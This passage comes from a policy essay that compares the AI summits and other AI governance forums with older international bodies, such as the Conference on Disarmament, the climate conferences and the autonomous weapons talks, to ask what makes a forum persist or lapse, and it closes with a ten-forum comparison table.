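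Velasco and colleagues observe that hosts mostly follow their own national priorities, so some dilution has little to do with sceptical states. A later host that cares about frontier risk should not assume that the French and Indian texts were the strongest the Americans would have accepted.

Dilution is also hard to reverse. Diplomats like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted, so a state that signed in New Delhi could treat the return of "risk" or "safety" in Geneva as a new demand. The Swiss would then have to bargain for language that 28 countries accepted much more readily at Bletchley.

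The trade can still be worth making if a smaller group takes on the commitment, as with the testing agreement at Bletchley and the gift baskets at the nuclear summits. But no such group in Paris or New Delhi took on the severe-risk thresholds ministers had promised in Seoul.

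## What decides whether a forum persists or lapses

The cyberspace conferences lapsed even though no major power seems to have boycotted them. Persuading governments to attend is therefore only part of what keeps a forum going.

Political scientists have studied why some international bodies last for generations while others disappear. They have looked mostly at formal organisations with a treaty and a staff, so their findings apply only loosely to summits.

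### How international organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 216 of 561 organisations created by governments since 1815 no longer existed. Scholars had long assumed that such organisations rarely die. She also found that governments often prefer to set up a new organisation rather than reform an old one, a pattern that AI forums seem to follow.

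Organisations with large and varied memberships tended to last longer. That is good news for the UN dialogue and perhaps for the AI summits, which have drawn in many more countries since Bletchley. But organisations that last also have more time to gain members, which may explain some of the link. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies external shocks, which no design can rule out, as a leading reason that organisations end.

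Debre and Dijkstra (2020) asked which features help an organisation withstand such pressure. They applied survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates how a feature changes the risk of dying over time, to 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. Only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect on whether an organisation died. They argue that a large staff copes well with outside pressure.

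This is the best evidence for giving the AI summits a permanent staff, but it is weaker than it looks because governments tend to give large staffs to organisations they already value and would probably have kept anyway. The finding is also about large bureaucracies, so it doesn't show that three or four officials in Geneva would make much difference.

Debre and Dijkstra also found that organisations were more likely to be replaced if their members wanted different things or their structures were weak. Both descriptions fit the AI summits. If the summits end, another forum will quite likely take over the subject, and the UN dialogue is an obvious candidate.

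When an international organisation ends, a successor often inherits part of it. Dijkstra and colleagues (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organisations that had ended and found that 21 passed on legal structures or assets. The International Refugee Organization, for example, shaped the design of the UN's refugee agency. The AI summits have no buildings or legal powers to pass on, but a successor could take over the International AI Safety Report.

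### The organisations that only look alive

Counting only the organisations that die misses those that still exist but achieve nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations since 1950. About 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead and nearly 38% were what she calls zombies, which merely continue to exist. The functioning ones tended to have secretariats that could attract talented staff and make policy on their own.

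If these proportions held for other subjects, a surviving forum would have roughly a two-in-five chance of being a zombie. They may not hold, because trade and investment figures show whether members of an economic organisation are cooperating, while a forum on AI risk has no equally convenient measure.

Gray also mentions an exception that fits the AI summits rather well. An organisation can stop producing any cooperation on its original subject and survive with a different mission. Since Paris, the summits have attracted investment and spread training and tools, while governments have dropped their work on severe-risk thresholds. One could fairly call the series alive if its purpose is now to bring AI into places like hospitals, or a zombie if its purpose is still to address the catastrophic risk that brought some people to Bletchley.

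In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with those in its past. By that test, the AI summits have a mixed record, because they have become much larger but less frequent.

### Why governments choose informal forums

Even if staff and treaties help an organisation to survive, governments keep creating forums without them. Such forums appeal to governments because they can organise themselves without giving up any autonomy to a body above them. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, call these forums "informal intergovernmental organizations" and give the G7 and similar groups as important examples. In a later paper on their dataset, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define them as recurring meetings of high-level state representatives with no treaty and no permanent secretariat.

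Kratsios asked for almost exactly that in New Delhi. The summits' informality is a weakness, but it is also one reason the Americans still come, because a government that rejects global governance can attend an informal summit without contradicting itself.

The number of informal forums has grown from 27 in 1990 to over 140, while the number of formal organisations has only risen from 320 to 340, according to Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance*. These totals don't show how many informal forums lapsed, and nobody has studied how such forums end as thoroughly as how formal organisations do.

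Vabulas and Snidal argue in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020) that established powers use informal forums to keep their privileges while adapting to a changing world, and that rising powers use them to change who gets what. The American record on AI fits this, since Washington prefers the G7 and Pax Silica. China's record fits less well, because its World AI Cooperation Organization has a founding agreement and a planned headquarters, which makes it much more formal than anything the United States has built for AI.

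The G7 is the best evidence that an informal forum can last. It has been meeting since 1975, although critics have called it a "global hot-tub party" (recalled in an early draft by Vabulas and Snidal, 2011). Its membership is small and fixed. Unlike the AI summits, it rotates hosting among its members, so everybody knows where the next summit will be.

### Thirty years without a treaty

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, by contrast, has plenty of structure but has produced very little. It has 65 member states and takes its mandate from a 1978 special session of the UN General Assembly rather than from a treaty. Its members negotiated the ban on chemical weapons and then, by 1996, the text of a ban on nuclear tests, but they have not produced a treaty since.

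In September 2013 Myanmar's foreign minister lamented the Conference on Disarmament's 17th consecutive year of stalemate, according to *Adoption of the 2013 annual report* (Irsten, 2013). By the same count, 2026 was the 30th. The conference has continued to operate despite the stalemate. Its annual report for 2024, which the United Nations published, covers subjects from radiological weapons to transparency in armaments. For 2026 it adopted an agenda of eight items, the last being the adoption of its report, and decided to resume consultations on whether the agenda needs a review.

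Pakistan, the last country to preside over the 2026 session, argued for continuity. Its ambassador said that the world would struggle to rebuild a body like the Conference, which brings together every militarily significant state and has decades of expertise. He also compared it to a bus that should not be blamed when its passengers cannot agree on a destination, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026).

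He is right that the membership is valuable, but the Conference decides by consensus, so any one member can block it from acting. Pakistan has itself used the rule for years to block talks on a treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons.

Governments that want a result have learned to bypass the Conference on Disarmament. When India blocked the nuclear test ban there in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. However, India never signed, and the treaty still cannot enter into force until certain states with nuclear technology ratify it.

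### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have a similar problem. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties also decide by consensus. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, and in October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The convention's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

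*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how diplomats weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed the proposal, but by Thursday evening diplomats had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

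Overnight the majority gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. Under the text at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, governments would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the wording on prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

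The conference therefore agreed on two more years of work by a group of government experts. The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, as saying governments were "pushing the can down the road".

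The campaigners' view is more accurate than Nakamitsu's, though hers has some merit. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, so drafting the instrument itself is a small step forward. But they must still agree by consensus, and so must the meeting that decides whether to make it binding, so Russia and the United States can each block the process at either stage.

Accounts differ on how much blame the Americans deserve. Løvold, of Lex International, names them alongside Russia in his headline. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relayed what diplomats told the Guardian, that Russia obstructed in bad faith while the American delegates looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can work hard for a compromise and still refuse a binding one. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

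Weakening a text does not guarantee agreement. In May 2026 the parties to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended a four-week review without agreement, for the third time in a row. Negotiators had cut concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for American and Russian arms talks from the text, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty's obligations still apply, though experts said its legitimacy had suffered. A failed AI summit would leave much less in place, because AI summits have no underlying treaty.

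### The climate conferences without Washington

The yearly UN climate conferences have continued despite the departure of the United States, a loss the AI summits may also face. The United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It left the 2015 Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month it also announced that it would leave the 1992 convention under which the conferences take place.

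The other governments kept meeting when the United States sent no senior delegation to the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil. Nearly 200 governments there still called for tripling the money that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change. The hardest question was whether to plan a move away from fossil fuels. More than 80 countries wanted such a plan, but oil producers kept it out of the final text even though the United States, the loudest opponent, was absent.

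The convention also protects the conferences from a shortage of hosts. Australia and Turkey both wanted the 2026 conference, and neither would give way for months, until they agreed that Turkey would host and Australia would lead the negotiations. Without an agreement, the meeting would have gone to Bonn, where the convention has its secretariat. The cyberspace conferences, by contrast, depended on a country volunteering to host, as India did.

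Money was a more serious worry, because the United States was supposed to pay about a fifth of the secretariat's core budget. Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover the gap in 2025. An organisation with a budget can lose its funding, but a donor can see from its accounts exactly how much is missing.

The UN climate conferences have been more productive than the Conference on Disarmament, partly because governments don't have to agree on everything before anyone acts. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and reports on its progress. Chairs have also occasionally overridden a lone objector, as Mexico's foreign minister did with Bolivia in 2010. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, although cheaper solar power probably explains much of the drop.

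### The rule that keeps everyone in the room

A forum with a legal mandate continues even when governments do nothing. The Conference on Disarmament will meet again unless governments decide to close it, which would take political effort, and few ambassadors want to be remembered for abolishing a disarmament body. The AI summits have no such mandate, so they end if no government offers to host.

A regular budget likewise keeps a forum going through bad years. The UN pays for meeting rooms, interpreters and staff, so no member has to justify a large bill to its own taxpayers. This also removes one of the few occasions when somebody would ask whether the meetings are still worth the money.

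The consensus rule does the most to keep powerful sceptics in a forum. Russia gives up very little by attending the talks on autonomous weapons, and while there it can block any wording it dislikes. If it left, it would lose that veto and the others could write a protocol without it. The isolation argument therefore works in these talks but fails at the AI summits, where a reluctant state has no veto to lose.

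A forum that decides by consensus can do only what its most reluctant member accepts. Members can't easily change this rule, since doing so would also need consensus. According to Antena 3, the convention on conventional weapons has produced no new law in 30 years, and states have made treaties elsewhere, such as the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined that ban.

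The AI summits have one advantage over these older bodies in that a host can publish a strong text if it accepts that some countries won't sign. France published its declaration without the American and British signatures, and no rule could have stopped it.

### Ten forums compared

The table sets the AI forums beside the older ones. The largest power is the United States in every case.

| Forum | Next meeting or host | Legal mandate | Secretariat | Committed sponsor | Useful product between meetings | Rival forum | Attitude of the largest power | Outcome by December 2026 |
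|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Hosts named to 2028 | None | None | Changes with the host | International AI Safety Report | UN dialogue; US–China talks | Refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi | Persists; little work on frontier risk |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No date known | None | Britain coordinates | Britain | Joint tests and guidance | Chinese evaluation initiative | Member, but absent from later joint tests | Persists; useful on a narrow task |
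| UN dialogue and panel | New York, May 2027 | UN resolution | UN staff | A majority of the General Assembly | The panel's reports | AI summits | Opposed, but sent an adviser | Persists; panel useful, dialogue unproven |
| US–China AI talks | Unconfirmed | None | None | Both presidents | None known | None that includes only the two | In favour | Stalled in 2024, resumed in 2026; no published result |
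| Nuclear Security Summits | None | None | None | United States | National pledges | IAEA | In favour | Lapsed by plan; very useful |
| Cyberspace conferences | None | None | None | Britain at first | Cyber training forum | UN expert talks | No known opposition | Lapsed by neglect; training forum survives |
| REAIM | Nairobi, April 2027 | None | None | Netherlands and South Korea | Regional consultations | UN talks on military AI | In favour, then refused to sign | Persists; fewer signatures |
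| Conference on Disarmament | Every year | UN mandate | UN staff | None | None | General Assembly | Attends | Survives in name only |
| Climate conferences | Every year, with a default venue | Treaty | Yes, in Bonn | Many, including the EU | National targets and reports | None of similar size | Leaving | Persists; useful but too slow |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Two more years of work | Treaty | UN staff | Brazil, Austria and others | Experts' draft texts | General Assembly; REAIM | Against binding rules | Persists; no rules yet |

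Some of these entries are judgements. Someone who values the diplomatic contacts at the Conference on Disarmament would object to describing it as "in name only". The UN dialogue has met only once, so its survival so far is little evidence that it will last.

### What separates the survivors

Only two of the ten forums have ended. The nuclear summits ended on purpose, so only the cyberspace conferences lapsed in the way that organisers of the AI summits have reason to fear.

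All four forums with a legal mandate are still running, but so are four of the six without one. If the two forums that ended had been picked at random from the ten, both would lack a mandate a third of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. The table also can't show whether the mandate or the staff matters more, because every forum with a mandate also has a secretariat. The larger studies suggest that staff matters, and they are stronger evidence for this than these ten cases.

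Having a next host does little to explain why a forum persists, because finding one is close to what persisting means. When the host comes forward is more informative. A forum that ends a meeting without a next host is at risk, but it can still recover. REAIM's third summit ended in February 2026 with no next host, and Kenya volunteered four months later. India had earlier rescued the cyberspace conferences in the same way, but when they needed a host again, no one came forward.

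Kenya had helped to run an earlier REAIM summit, and the Netherlands and South Korea were still promoting the subject at the UN. The cyberspace conferences seem to have had no comparable group of governments behind them by 2017. A forum is probably safer with several interested sponsors than with one very committed one, since the nuclear summits had the strongest sponsor of all but depended on a single president.

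The other factors do not separate the survivors at all:

- **A useful product.** The cyberspace conferences created a training forum that is still going, and this did not save them. The Conference on Disarmament produces almost nothing and survives.
- **A rival forum.** Nearly every forum in the table has one.
- **American support.** Washington backed the nuclear summits, which ended, and is leaving the climate conferences, which continue.

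The last of these deserves some caution. In an early draft of their study of withdrawals, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the exit of a dominant regional power could prompt reform and strengthen an organisation, while several departures together raised the risk that it would cease to exist. But the organisations they studied had treaties and staff to sustain them, and no informal series in the table has yet lost the United States entirely.

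Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a fair sample. Researchers and journalists rarely write about forums that met once and vanished, so a table of well-known forums makes informal series look more durable than they are. The AI forums are also very young. The summits have existed for three years, and the cyberspace conferences were still doing well at that age.

### Useful is a different question

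In these cases, whether a forum survived had little to do with how useful it was. The nuclear summits stopped despite producing measurable results, while the Conference on Disarmament has continued for a decade since then without agreeing on a treaty. An organiser who cared only about survival would probably succeed by copying the Conference's UN mandate and its veto for every member.

The more useful forums let willing governments act without waiting for the others. Countries at the nuclear summits joined group pledges called gift baskets, climate negotiators let each country choose its own target, and the safety institutes ran their later joint tests without the United States. These forums also had someone to check on progress, either a president at the next summit or an office that collects national reports. The AI summits are free to work this way, and did so at Bletchley and Seoul. France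 and India abandoned the approach when they hosted, although no veto forced them to.

Willing countries can achieve only a limited amount without the others, and less on AI than on uranium or carbon. Each country that gives up its uranium removes some danger whatever its neighbours do, but an agreement on frontier AI does little without the countries where the leading developers are based.
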